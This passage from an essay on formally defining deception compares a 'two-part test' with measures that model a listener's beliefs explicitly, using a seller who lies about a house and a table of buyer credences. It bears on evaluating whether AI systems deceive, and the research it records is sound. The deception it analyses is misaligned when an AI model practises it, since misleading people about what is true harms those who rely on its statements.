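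The standard versions idealise the believer by assuming that T believes every logical consequence of its beliefs and never contradicts itself, which isn't true of people. Belief is also all or nothing unless the logician adds probabilities. A formula such as B_T φ, like a causal game with beliefs added by hand, describes what follows if T believes φ but gives an observer no way to find out whether T does.

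### What explicit beliefs add and what they cost

Representing the listener's belief explicitly gives sensible results for the user with the suitcases and for T at the bridge, two cases that the two-part test gets wrong.

But the results depend on quantities that nobody observes directly. Suppose that a seller falsely says that a house is big, and that the buyer's credence was 0.5. The amount of harm depends on how much she trusts the seller:

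| Buyer's assumed error rate for sellers (ε) | Credence that the house is big | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

A buyer in the last row thinks that sellers usually say the opposite of the truth, so the lie moves her belief closer to the truth. An honest statement would mislead her, just as some of Sutter's senders hoped that a true message would mislead a distrustful receiver. A modeller who assumes a naive listener would get the direction of her belief change wrong for both the lie and the honest statement.

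A researcher would need to measure the buyer's credence both before and after the conversation to tell whether the seller misled her. A buyer who starts at 0.5 and trusts the seller ends at 0.9, and so does a buyer who was already at 0.9 because of a photograph and ignored the seller. The seller has misled only the first buyer. However, asking about her credence beforehand may itself change it.

The two-part test requires none of these measurements, and in a simulated game anyone who repeats its calculation will get the same answer. When a measure represents the belief explicitly, two researchers could get different answers because they chose different priors or different language models to stand in for the listener. Reproducible results matter to a developer who has to show a regulator or a customer that a system passed a test.

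That reproducibility is less useful with people, because the two-part test also depends on assumptions about what they want and what they would have done. Asking people for their credence before and after a conversation is no more speculative than guessing what they would have decided, and it also works for people who had no decision to make.
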